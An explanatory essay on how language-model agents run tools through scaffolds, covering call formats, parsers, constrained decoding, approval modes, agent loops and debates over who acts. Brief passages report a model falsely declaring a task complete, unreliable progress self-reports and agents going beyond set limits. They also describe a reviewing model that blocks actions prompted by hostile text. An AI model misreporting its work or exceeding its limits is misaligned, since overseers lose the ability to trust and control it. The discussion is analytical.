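# How language models run tools through surrounding software, with and without a person in between

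## What a language model produces and how a program can act on it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Most people know these models from chat services like ChatGPT and Claude, but people also use them to edit files, fill in web forms and write to suppliers. The model only produces text, so another program has to carry out these actions. That program reads the model's text, runs any command written in an agreed form, and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

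*What is an agent?*, a June 2026 introduction for programmers, shows the whole sequence in a small example. The programmer gives the model two operations, one that lists the files in a folder and one that deletes a file, then types one sentence asking it to delete all the csv files (csv is a common format for tables of data). The model produces a short structured message that names the listing operation. Ellmer, an ordinary program that passes messages between the programmer and the model, runs the operation and sends back five file names, including a.csv and b.csv. The model then produces two commands, each naming the delete operation and one of the csv files. Ellmer deletes both files and reports success, and the model writes that it has deleted two csv files.

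The sample code in OpenAI's guide to function calling, another name for tool use, includes a function called send_email. As printed, the function only displays the address and message on the programmer's screen and returns the status "sent". A model connected to it would receive "sent" even though no email had gone out. If the programmer replaced the line that displays the message with a connection to a mail server, the same model output would send a real email.

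### Basic terms

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model produces one token at a time, whether it is writing a poem or a command. BentoML, a company that makes software for running models, points out in its handbook that a model calling a function is still predicting the next token.

The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. In the csv example, ellmer has to resend the entire conversation with every request because the service hosting the model keeps nothing between requests. The list of file names can influence the deletions only because ellmer sends it to the model again.

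A tool is an operation that outside software can perform for the model, such as a web search or a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). The developer gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments it takes. This information goes into the model's context, and OpenAI bills for it as input. The code that runs the tool stays outside the context. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, its model Claude sees the description of a developer's tool and the result that comes back, but never the code. The model in the email example would therefore have no way to tell that its message reached no one.

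A tool call is model output that names a tool and gives its arguments in a form a program can read. For a question about the weather in Paris, it might consist of the name get_weather and the argument "Paris". Language models can write such calls reliably partly because of their training. OpenAI presents tools to its models in a syntax they were trained on, and Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used Anthropic's standard tools for running commands and editing files.

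A tool result is the text or image that enters the context after a tool has run. In ellmer's message format, it has the role "user", the same role as the person's request. This label can mislead, because a program wrote the result and the person may never have read it.

The scaffold is the software that builds the model's input, reads the tool calls, runs them and returns the results. Many authors call it a harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that some writers use "scaffold" only for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the software that executes the run. They drop the distinction because in practice the software keeps rebuilding its prompts and tool lists while it runs. A web chat page is a scaffold, and so are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two programs for writing software. Some scaffolds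 run on the user's computer and others on the model company's servers, where Anthropic carries out Claude's web searches.

An agent is a language model together with a scaffold and tools that let it take actions. Definitions vary. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) settled on a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", after collecting 211 definitions from other people. *What is an agent?* also requires repetition, so it excludes a model that makes a single call to look up today's date. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) is looser and treats even one answer with no tools as a limiting case of an agent. In a later post, Willison (2025) quoted a vaguer definition from OpenAI's press material, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". How independently an agent works depends on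 what the people around it still have to do.

### Five arrangements, by how much a person does

A tool call is human-mediated if it takes effect only after a person runs or approves it. The calls in the top three rows of this table are human-mediated, and those in the bottom two are not.

| Arrangement | Who decides that the call goes ahead | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | A person | The same person, who pastes the output back |
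| Person as tool | A person | A person, for a step that no tool covers |
| Approval by a person | A person, call by call | A program |
| Check by a program | A program | A program |
| No check | Nobody, once the model has produced the call | A program |

A person can run a model's commands by copy and paste, without special software. Someone whose laptop has run out of space asks a chatbot for help, copies the command it suggests into a terminal window, and pastes the output back into the chat. Because the person does the scaffold's job, the model's output does not need to follow a strict format, and an instruction like "open the settings and look under storage" is enough. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, writes that with a model that has no tools "you become its hands". He adds that the model then works with incomplete information about what is happening, and that a wrong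 guess can waste hours of the user's time.

When a person acts as a tool, most of the work runs automatically and the person does the rest. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent operates a web browser, and when a site requires a login, it pauses and prompts the user to take over. Android Authority's *Welcome to dystopia* (2025) describes how its reporter had to help the agent past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

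The gap can also be physical. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model could search the web and send emails, but it could not stock the shelves. Anthropic published a version of its instructions, which explain that people at the firm Andon Labs can restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee. The model emailed restocking requests without anyone's approval, but a person had to do the restocking. Andon Labs has since moved on to whole shops and cafés, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agents there hire staff and manage supplies with no human decision-maker. People in such an arrangement can evidently do much of the work while having little say over it.

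In some systems, a person must approve an action before the software carries it out. When ChatGPT proposes a booking in its cloud browser, OpenAI advises the user to check the website, recipient, dates and price before confirming. Similarly, Claude Code's Manual mode pauses for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or access the network.

Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews proposed actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar systems or seem to stem from hostile text that Claude has read. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the person. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for subscribers in August 2026, and in recent versions interactive sessions on every plan start in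 it. Another mode, meant for automated jobs, uses a simpler check. Claude Code refuses any action that would normally need a person's approval unless it is on a fixed list the developer has allowed in advance.

Calls that run without a check are common. A chatbot usually searches the web at once, and users don't expect to approve each search. In the csv example, ellmer also deleted the files as soon as the commands arrived. Claude Code has a mode called bypassPermissions, which asks for approval or refuses only for a few actions, such as certain dangerous deletions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

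One session can mix several of these arrangements. In auto mode, Claude Code reads most files without review, sends most shell commands to the second model, and stops for the user where the user has written a rule requiring it. It therefore makes more sense to classify each call by how it came to run than to classify the whole product. Gertler and colleagues describe a scaffold as having a permission model that sorts actions into automatic, needing approval and prohibited. Their sample research agent searches and reads freely but needs the user's approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form.

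### Four views of what acts

Nobody disputes the mechanics of the csv example. People disagree about how to describe them, and about what follows for testing and supervising models.

One view is that the model only writes requests and other software carries them out. Anthropic's documentation states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* likewise says that the model selects a tool and the application validates and executes the request. If this description is right, whoever controls the surrounding software controls what can happen, and a model without tools can only write.

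A rival view is that a model in a tool-use loop does act. Willison's definition implies this, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt to them. In their account, the scaffold keeps this cycle going without needing a person to steer it. The csv example gives the view some support, because the choice of a.csv came from the model's output and not from any line of ellmer's code. An account that names only ellmer as the actor leaves that choice out. But Willison also writes that agents, unlike people, cannot form their own goals or take responsibility for what they do.

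A third group of authors attributes ability to the model and its harness (the software around it) together. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness. Gertler and colleagues conclude that a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) describes the pair, even when the published table lists only the model. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. Researchers can test both claims by changing the harness while keeping the model fixed.

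The last view is that a person remains in charge as long as a person approves the calls. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting tools to models, and *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, reflects this view by recommending that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. In such specifications "should" is weaker than "must", and the same page lets developers arrange approval as they like. The view assumes that people read what they approve and can tell a harmful command from a harmless one. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it wrote that manual review can become a habit, which casts doubt on whether people read the calls. The direct test is to show people a harmful call during ordinary work and count how many refuse it.

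## The view that the model only writes requests and other software acts

The strongest support for this view comes from following a single tool call and noting which program performs each step. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, are convenient for this because anyone can download and run them. OpenAI (2025) also published a guide to their exact input and output text, which follows the harmony response format. Developers who use a model through a commercial service normally don't see this text because the service's software converts it.

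### One call from start to finish

The guide's example is a question about the weather in San Francisco. Before the model produces anything, a program assembles the context. It writes some general instructions, then the developer's instructions, then a section that describes each available function in a notation resembling the programming language TypeScript. Without its comments, the entry for the weather function reads:

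```
type get_current_weather = (_: {
  location: string,
  format?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;
```

The function requires a location, given as text. It also accepts a temperature scale, which must be one of two words. The question mark makes the scale optional. The user's question comes after the tools, followed by the opening of a message from the "assistant", the role the model plays. The program stops there, and the model has to continue the text.

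The model receives all this as numbers, one for each token. Besides the tokens for ordinary text, the harmony format has seven special tokens that mark the structure of the conversation. For example, one opens a message, and another separates a message's heading from its content.

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An ordinary routine then picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. In the example, the model first produces a note that it needs the weather function. It then opens a second message, which reads as follows without its special tokens:

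```
commentary to=functions.get_current_weather json {"location":"San Francisco"}
```

Harmony uses the label "commentary" for calls to a developer's functions, and the function's name follows "to=". The word "json" means that the arguments are in JSON, a common way to write data as pairs of names and values inside curly brackets. The model's last token, number 200012, marks the end of a call. The token has no effect by itself, so OpenAI tells developers to make their software stop generating text when it appears.

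The developer's program now reads the function's name from the heading and the arguments from the content. It checks the arguments against a schema, which is a formal description of what the function accepts. Then it looks up the function and runs it. In the programming language Python, the core of this can be very short:

```
try:
    arguments = json.loads(text)
    validate(arguments, schemas[name])
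    result = functions[name](**arguments)
except Exception as error:
    result = "Error: " + str(error)
```

The first line after "try" turns the call's text into data. The second raises an error if the location is missing or the scale is, say, "kelvin". The third finds the function in a list the developer wrote and runs it. Only this line can contact a weather service. If any of the three fails, the program stores an error message instead of a result.

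In OpenAI's example the function reports sunshine and a temperature of 20. The program writes this into a new message, again shown without special tokens:

```
functions.get_current_weather to=assistant commentary {"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}
```

Finally, the program adds the opening of another assistant message and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which has so far written only a note, a function name and the name of a city. The model can then write an answer for the user or another call.

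### Five ways to write a call

ReAct, a method published in 2022, uses a different convention from Harmony. The model alternates between writing a thought and writing an action, which is a line of ordinary text such as Search[San Francisco weather]. A program looks for that pattern in the output, runs the search and adds the result as an observation. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found that seven still use a ReAct loop as their main structure.

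This kind of pattern matching can fail if the model phrases the line slightly differently. In 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which gives the developer's program a function name and JSON arguments in separate fields. Anthropic now advises developers to have the model report a decision through a tool call instead of writing a pattern to extract it from the model's prose.

JSON is awkward for long text such as computer code, because quotation marks and line breaks inside the text need extra symbols. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a format that avoids this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so outsiders can run it with their own software. In the format, as documented by vLLM, an open-source program for running models, three special tokens open, close and separate the parts of a call. One sample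 call gives a tool called python an argument called "code", with the value print(1) written exactly as a programmer would type it. Values that are not text still appear as JSON.

Special tokens also help keep users from forging calls. When vLLM builds the context for Kimi K3, it gives the structural markers their own token numbers and encodes everything from users and tools as ordinary text, so a user who types the characters of a marker does not produce the marker. Output is less secure because the program turns the tokens back into characters before it looks for calls. If a text argument contains the characters of a closing marker, the program treats the argument as ending there. DeepSeek V3.2's call markers are not special tokens at all, according to a comment in the vLLM code that reads them.

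The model can also write the call as code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the CodeAct method, whose developers argued that running code can do everything separate tool calls do. A single piece of code can call one function, sort the results and pass them to another. OpenAI's Codex, one of the eleven coding agents in the study, can run tool calls as code. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, gives the model a single tool that runs shell commands.

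For software without a programming interface, the call can describe mouse and keyboard actions. Anthropic publishes tool schemas for controlling a desktop and a browser, and the developer's application does the clicking and typing. The model's output is still a structured message that names an action and gives its details.

| Format | Example of what the model writes | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
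| Line of text | Search[San Francisco weather] | Finds the pattern and runs the search |
| JSON function call | get_current_weather with {"location":"San Francisco"} | Reads the arguments and runs the named function |
| Trained-in markers | The same name and argument between special tokens | Finds the markers, then does the same |
| Code | print(get_current_weather("San Francisco")) | Runs the code |
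| Mouse and keyboard | A left click and two screen coordinates | Clicks there and returns a picture of the screen |

A parser is a program that picks calls out of a model's output, and different families of models often need different parsers. The documentation for Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models, has separate entries for Llama 4, which writes calls as Python lists, and Phi-4, which writes the word "functools" before a JSON list. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, was trained on nine combinations of three ways to describe tools and three ways to write calls. Its developers then chose Markdown, a simple text notation, for the descriptions because it took about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON. The notation affects token count and reliability, but any notation can trigger the same function if the parser can read it.

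### Making an invalid call impossible

Describing a format in the context makes the model likely to follow it, but OpenAI warns that this does not guarantee a match with the schema. For a guarantee, developers use constrained decoding. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and rules out all the others. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the standard rule. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability q(t) is:

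q(t) = p(t) / α, if the schema allows t

q(t) = 0, if the schema forbids t

Here α is the sum of the model's probabilities for the allowed tokens. Dividing by α makes these probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model has reached the temperature scale in the weather call, and each possible word is a single token. The model gives "kelvin" a probability of 0.6, "celsius" 0.3 and "fahrenheit" 0.1. The schema forbids "kelvin", the most likely word, so α is 0.4. The new probabilities are 0.75 for "celsius", 0.25 for "fahrenheit" and zero for "kelvin".

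A small α means the software is overriding most of what the model would have written. Reddy and colleagues measure this distortion as log(1/α) at each step and show that it adds up over the whole output. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and could write only a JSON object containing the answer. It gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote a draft without the constraint and the software applied the constraint afterwards, it gave the correct answer, 14. On a set of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised a small model's share of correct and valid answers from 15% to 39%.

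For calls to web services, constraints can improve accuracy as well as form. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) had models write code that calls services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They translated each service's published specification into constraints, which eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. The number of correct calls rose by 143% or 209% on average, depending on how much of the call the researchers had already filled in. But these constraints check only whether a call is legal, so a request to delete the wrong calendar event would pass.

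Constraints can also change whether the model calls a tool at all. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave small Qwen3 models questions with lists of ten tools, of which either one or none fitted the question. The smallest model, limited to a one-line answer in English, chose the right tool in 16.5% of the cases that needed one. When the software allowed only the ten names and the word "None", this rose to 43%, but the share of cases in which the model correctly declined to use a tool fell from 59% to 35.5%.

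Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave models tasks that required a search and asked for the final answer as JSON. When the software enforced the JSON schema from the first token, several open-weight models that had called tools without the schema stopped calling them. One filled a field with the words "Simulated Web Search Results". Qwen models begin a tool call with an angle bracket, which the schema did not allow, so the software set its probability to zero at every step. The models called tools again when the researchers let them finish using the tools before enforcing the schema.

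The models, instructions and tools were the same with and without the schema, so the change must have come from the software setting. Developers can also use such a setting to force a call. When a developer using Kimi K3 in vLLM marks tool use as required, vLLM by default constrains the output to the tool-call section.

### What happens to a malformed call

When the model's output is not constrained, the people who write the parser decide what happens to a faulty call. The vLLM parser for Kimi K3 drops a call that has no tool name. If an argument should be a number but is not valid JSON, the parser passes the raw characters to the next program, which has to handle them. If the parser fails, it returns the model's whole output as an ordinary reply.

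One developer described the last kind of outcome in a forum thread, *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. The agent worked well on questions that took a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed about five or more, the model's raw call sometimes appeared on the screen, and the scaffold treated it as the final answer and ended the run. The scaffold had parsed the earlier calls in the same run correctly.

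Some software reports the fault instead. In another thread, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, the hosting company Groq wrote that its service had become better at detecting failed calls and would return an error so the customer's program could resend the request. Other scaffolds put the error message into the context so the model can write a corrected call.

A programmer's account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much can depend on this software. On Moonshot AI's own service, a test of 4,000 requests to the earlier model Kimi K2 produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no schema errors. When the programmer ran a downloaded copy of the model in vLLM, the same test produced only 218 valid calls.

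The software had three faults. It sometimes left out the tokens that open the assistant's message, so the model continued the text instead of replying. It also inserted stray characters into the context wherever an earlier message was empty. Finally, its parser required a label like "functions.search:2", so when the model wrote "search:2", the parser raised an error and discarded an otherwise usable call.

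After repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls, but more than 300 still failed the schema check. In some of the failures, the model had called a tool that was not listed in the request. Moonshot AI's service prevents such calls with constrained decoding.

Only the parser fault fits the view well, because there the model wrote a call and the software discarded it. The other two faults changed what the model read, and therefore what it wrote. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* likewise warns that prompts in the wrong format make function calling worse. The surrounding software therefore shapes which requests the model makes, as well as carrying them out.

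### What the mechanism proves

The argument for this view is that the model's output isn't enough to produce an effect on its own. The same characters can start a search, appear on a screen as nonsense or be discarded, depending on the program that receives them. Developers also decide which tools the model can call. Rombaut found that the number ranged from none in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, although both are programs for working on code.

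A model's output can have an effect even when the product is said to have "no tools". Aider leaves the user to find the relevant files, but it extracts proposed edits from the model's reply and applies them. Barbaste and colleagues count thirteen formats in which Aider accepts edits. The effect of the output therefore depends on what the product's software does with the model's text, whether or not the developer calls anything a tool.

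Few views are more useful for controlling a system. If a developer removes the delete function from the weather program's list, the model can't call it, whatever it writes. A check on the arguments also works whatever the model writes, as long as the check covers the harmful cases and no other tool offers a way around it.

The argument is less convincing as an account of who acts. A manager who emails an order to a warehouse also only writes, and other people pack and ship the goods. Most people would still say that the manager ordered the goods. Where the physical effect took place does not settle whose choice it was. Someone who denies that the model acted needs a further reason why its choice of words should not count as a choice in the way the manager's does.

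In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, describes a language model as a system that models how word forms are distributed in text and that people use to output likely next words repeatedly. In her account, talk of such systems "reasoning" may reflect how testers interpret the output more than what the system does. If she is right, the comparison between a model and a manager giving an order fails, because the manager means something by the order. Her description concerns language models in general, so applying it to tool calls is a further step. It also leaves a practical problem, because a command can delete a file even if the model meant nothing by it.

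### Tools that run on the model company's servers

In the weather example, the developer's program receives the model's request before the tool runs. It can refuse the call, record it or ask a person first. Anthropic calls tools run this way client-executed and reports that functions written by developers make up the vast majority of tool use.

Anthropic's servers run the calls for web search, web page retrieval, code execution and tool search, so these are called server-executed tools. The developer switches the tool on when sending the request. The servers then run the model, read its calls, carry them out and return the results to the model, sometimes several times. The calls have usually run by the time the developer's program receives the response, which contains a record of them.

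There are exceptions. If the servers reach their limit on repetitions, they return an unfinished response, which the developer's program can send back so that the model can continue. If the model requests a server tool and one of the developer's own tools at the same time, the server tool does not run until the developer's program has returned the other tool's result.

When one company supplies both the model and the software that runs its tools, the view is still right that software carries out every call. But the developer's program does not decide on each call. The developer chose earlier to switch the tool on, and reading the record afterwards cannot take back a request that has already reached someone else's website. This arrangement also makes it harder to distinguish from outside between what the model writes and what the software does.

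Moonshot AI uses an in-between arrangement for its official tools. The model's call goes to the developer's program, which sends the function name and arguments to a Moonshot AI address. The company runs the tool and returns the output only after the developer's program has passed on the call. Knowing where the code runs is therefore not enough to know who had the chance to stop it.

### Whether responsibility stays with people

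Many critics care less about the mechanism than about who takes the blame. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to saying that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were "going rogue" when they went well beyond the limits someone should have set for them. It argues that the phrase suits the companies because the public may come to see the agents as autonomous and overlook the people responsible. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) makes a similar point about proposals to grant AI systems legal personhood, warning of "responsibility laundering", in which people could blame the agent for what they themselves had set up.

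Neither argument depends on the claim that the surrounding software acts and the model doesn't. A company could be responsible for an agent that does act, much as an employer can be liable for what an employee does at work. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents Without Agency* goes further and rejects the assumption that agency belongs to an individual system at all. It argues that agency arises from social interactions and depends partly on the observer and the legal setting. This undercuts the claim that the scaffold acts on its own as much as the claim that the model does.

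An article on AIhub disputes that this mechanism shows who is to blame. It argues that the actions of such systems emerge from training data, design goals and live inputs in ways that nobody fully controls, so the usual search for one person at fault fails. The weather call suggests that this is too sweeping, because the developer wrote the function, described it to the model and connected it to a real service, and anyone can find those decisions in the code.

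The objection is stronger when the tool can do many things. A weather function does one thing, which its developer foresaw. The shell tool in Mini-SWE-agent accepts any command as a string, so a schema check can confirm little more than that the string is present. A developer who offers such a tool without further checks has agreed in advance to commands that nobody has read. Investigators of an accident would find the decision to allow shell commands in the developer's code, but the harmful command itself only in the model's output.

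## The view that a model in a tool loop acts on its own

If a user asks about the weather and the program offers the model only one function, the model's call is weak evidence that it acts on its own. The evidence is stronger when a program runs the model's calls one after another, because each result can change what the model does next and no person has to read anything in between.

### The loop

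The core of such a program is short:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output to the user
    for each call in output:
        result = run(call)
        add result to context
```

The "run(call)" line stands for all the parsing and checking a single call needs. If the call fails, the result is an error message. The code does not wait for a person at any point.

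Commercial products use the same cycle. Anthropic recommends that developers who run their own tools continue the loop as long as its service gives "tool_use" as the reason the model's output ended. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and notes that one user message could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

### A worked example

Anthropic illustrates its loop with a request to fix failing tests, which are small programs that check whether other code gives the right answers. The following invented example is similar, except that the first repair is incomplete. A user opens a folder containing an online shop's code and types "Fix the failing test".

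| Step | The model's call | The result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Failure in pricing.py: a 10% discount on 100 should give 90 but gives 110 |
| 2 | Read pricing.py | The file's text, including "price + price * discount / 100" |
| 3 | Change the plus to a minus | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | New failure: coupons worth 120% on 100 should give 0 but give −20 |
| 5 | Set the lowest possible price to 0 | File saved |
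| 6 | Run the tests | All tests pass |

The model then writes that it has fixed the test. This output contains no tool call, so the program shows it to the user and stops.

The model got the name pricing.py from the first error message and used it in its second call. It needed the text of the file to write the first edit. The test had stopped at its first wrong answer, so the problem with large coupons appeared only after that edit. If the test had passed in step 4, the model would probably have finished there. The loop's code contains no file name, minus sign or minimum price, and the same code could be used to repair a train timetable.

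A tool loop can also run without returning real results to the model. Rombaut found that in one mode the coding agent Agentless answers every edit call with "File is successfully edited", whatever the model wrote, and applies the edits later. The model therefore cannot react to the effects of its calls.

### Stopping

In the pseudocode, the loop ends when the model produces an output without a tool call. The work may still be unfinished, because the output may be a question for the user, a refusal or text cut off at the length limit.

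Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks (kits of ready-made scaffold code) decide whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model produces. OpenAI's and Anthropic's kits stop at an output without tool calls, smolagents provides a tool called final_answer, and CAMEL stops when the text contains CAMEL_TASK_DONE. Three others rely on the program's own records or a fixed limit, and the last one's documentation is unclear. The researchers picked the frameworks by hand, so the count shows that model-controlled stopping is common but not exactly how common.

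A model can wrongly signal that its task is done. In one test run, an OpenAI model had to raise the speed of a simulated mobile connection to at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, called the tool that declares the task done, and the program stopped.

In another test, Wang and colleagues told models to label each message to a simulated customer with the stage the task had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label at most 11.5% of the time while the work was under way, and almost 90% of the time once the task was complete. After the researchers removed some formatting that their parser rejected, the newer GPT-6 Astra's labels were all correct during the work, but only 48% were correct at completion. The labels did not control the loop, so these errors did not cut any run short, but they suggest that a model's report of its progress is a poor basis for deciding when to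 stop the loop.

Developers can add limits that do not depend on the model. Anthropic's kit lets them cap the number of passes through the loop or the cost of a run. With a cap of three passes, the pricing example would have ended after the first edit, leaving the shop owing money to customers with large coupons. A limit does not undo earlier calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as a typical cap. It also recommends stopping a run that has made no progress, for example when the last three outputs are identical.

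Some developers leave such limits out. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool without any effective bound. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, less than 1% of those scanned, although their scanner missed some cases. In 26 of the 68, the exit depended on the model's output. When the model returns an empty answer, an assistant among NVIDIA's example projects adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the context and tries again, with no maximum number of attempts. The scan doesn't show whether any of these loops actually ran indefinitely.

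### Parallel calls, delegation and a full context

One model output can contain several calls. In Anthropic's kit, tools that only read can run at the same time, while tools that change something run one after another to avoid interfering with each other. Parallel calls save time, but the model has to write them all before it gets any results. In the pricing example, it could have read five files at once, but it needed the result of the first edit before it could write the second.

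A tool call can also start another agent. Rombaut found this in five of the 13 coding agents he studied. OpenAI's Codex gives the model tools to start a second agent, send it messages, wait for it and close it, and the program limits how many levels of agents can be started this way. In OpenCode the model picks from specialist agents, such as one for planning and one for exploring, and the program fixes what each may do. In Anthropic's kit the second agent returns only its final answer, so the first model has no record of the steps behind it.

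Each call and result makes the context longer, and every model has a maximum context length. Most scaffolds handle this by compaction, replacing older material with something shorter. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Anthropic says its summaries may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation, so it advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the program adds to every request.

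Rombaut counted seven strategies for managing context in 13 agents. Mini-swe-agent has none and crashes when the context is full. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has the model write a summary and then check it for lost information. Cline gives the model a tool for requesting a summary.

Compaction, in which a summary replaces the early messages of a long run, matters to the dispute about who acts because it can weaken the user's control over the run. Afterward, the model may receive the user's wishes only in words that a model wrote.

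### Why programs return errors to the model

A long loop without a person would rarely finish if every faulty call ended it. Suppose that 1% of a model's calls are malformed, and that each call's chance of failing is independent of the others. The chance that 200 calls in a row all succeed is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

Now suppose the program returns an error message and the model gets one retry per call, again with an independent 1% chance of failure. Both attempts fail with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the chance of getting through all 200 calls is

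(1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 0.98, or 98%.

The documentation for Strands Agents, another agent kit, describes this design in *Agent Loop*. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries an invalid call two or three times, with corrections, before apologizing to the user.

It is optimistic to assume that a retry's outcome is independent of the first attempt, because whatever caused the first mistake may cause it again. If half of the retries failed, the chance of completing 200 calls would be 0.995^200, or about 37%. However, an informative error message can make the second attempt more likely to succeed than the first.

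METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do, saw an agent both recover from mistakes and get stuck when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. In one run, the agent sent a shell command to its Python tool, then returned to valid commands. METR also took ten failed runs, went back to the point where the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, and had the model retry that step until it avoided the mistake. Four of the runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent repeated the same or nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens.

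The calculation covers only calls that produce an error. A valid command that deletes the wrong file produces no error, so the loop continues.

### Who chooses the next step in 13 coding agents

Some programs call a model repeatedly but do not leave the next step to it. Rombaut's study also compared its 13 coding agents on this point.

| What chooses the next step | Coding agents | Tools the model can call |
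|---|---|---|
| The user | Aider | None |
| The scaffold | Agentless, AutoCodeRover | At most 1 in Agentless, 8 in AutoCodeRover |
| The scaffold between stages, the model within each | Prometheus | 17, with at most 12 at a time |
| The model | SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, OpenHands, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode, DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools | From 1 in mini-swe-agent to 37 in Moatless Tools |

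Seven of the nine agents in the last row mainly use a ReAct loop. The other two, DARS-Agent and Moatless Tools, explore several possible next steps as branches of a tree. Eleven of the 13 agents combine more than one kind of loop. Even in Aider, where the user starts each round of edits, the software then runs tests on its own and sends any errors back to the model, up to a set number of times.

The number of tools is a poor measure of how much a model can do. In all nine agents in the last row, the model can read, search, edit and run code. Mini-swe-agent provides all of this through one shell tool, while Moatless Tools has six separate tools for searching alone.

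Rombaut did the classification alone, with AI assistance, and covered only agents with public source code, which excludes Claude Code. The programs have also changed since then. Still, the table shows that the view in this section can't be true of all systems that put a model in a program. In Agentless, the model writes the repairs but doesn't choose what happens next. The scaffold runs a fixed series of stages, prompts the model for 20 separate repairs by default, and picks one by majority vote.

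### The argument that the model acts

In the pricing example, the user typed four words and made no further choices. The people who wrote the loop had never seen the shop's code. Yet a particular sign in a particular file was changed during the run, and the decision to change it first appeared in the model's output. Since no person chose these steps, supporters of this view conclude that the model did.

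To show that a model in a tool loop acts on its own, a supporter of this view has to show that its calls fit the results and serve the task, as the minimum price did after the −20. Running without a person is not enough, since a thermostat can do that for years and few people would say that it acts on its own. The thermostat's maker decided in advance what it would do at each temperature. Nobody has made such a list for a coding agent, but unpredictability is not enough either, since a program that picked commands by rolling dice would also be unpredictable.

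Real runs offer mixed evidence that a model in a tool loop acts on its own. METR reported that its GPT-4o agent explored systematically, used feedback efficiently, and formed and tested hypotheses, but could also give up without warning. On one of the easiest tasks, the agent had to find the word behind a scrambled code. It wrote a program to search for the word, and after this single attempt it submitted "fence", apparently at random.

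A second argument comes from changing the model while keeping the program the same. METR ran several models on 77 tasks, giving each a simple scaffold with tools for running shell commands, running Python code and submitting an answer. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold differed only in minor ways between models, so most of the variation in results must have come from the models. These models are long out of date, but the reasoning applies to newer ones.

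Swapping the model while keeping the scaffold fixed can show that the model affects the outcome, which even people who think that only the software acts can accept. New tires can change a car's lap times even though tires don't drive the car, and changing the scaffold around a fixed model can also change what gets done. To show that the model chooses the steps, a supporter of this view still needs the first argument, about where the particular decisions came from.

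Tree search makes the first argument harder to apply. In Moatless Tools, the model can propose actions along several branches while a separate component scores the results. Ordinary search code then uses those scores and a count of earlier visits to decide which branch to continue. Rombaut lists this agent as one in which the model drives the loop, but in this mode the code chooses which of the model's proposals to pursue.

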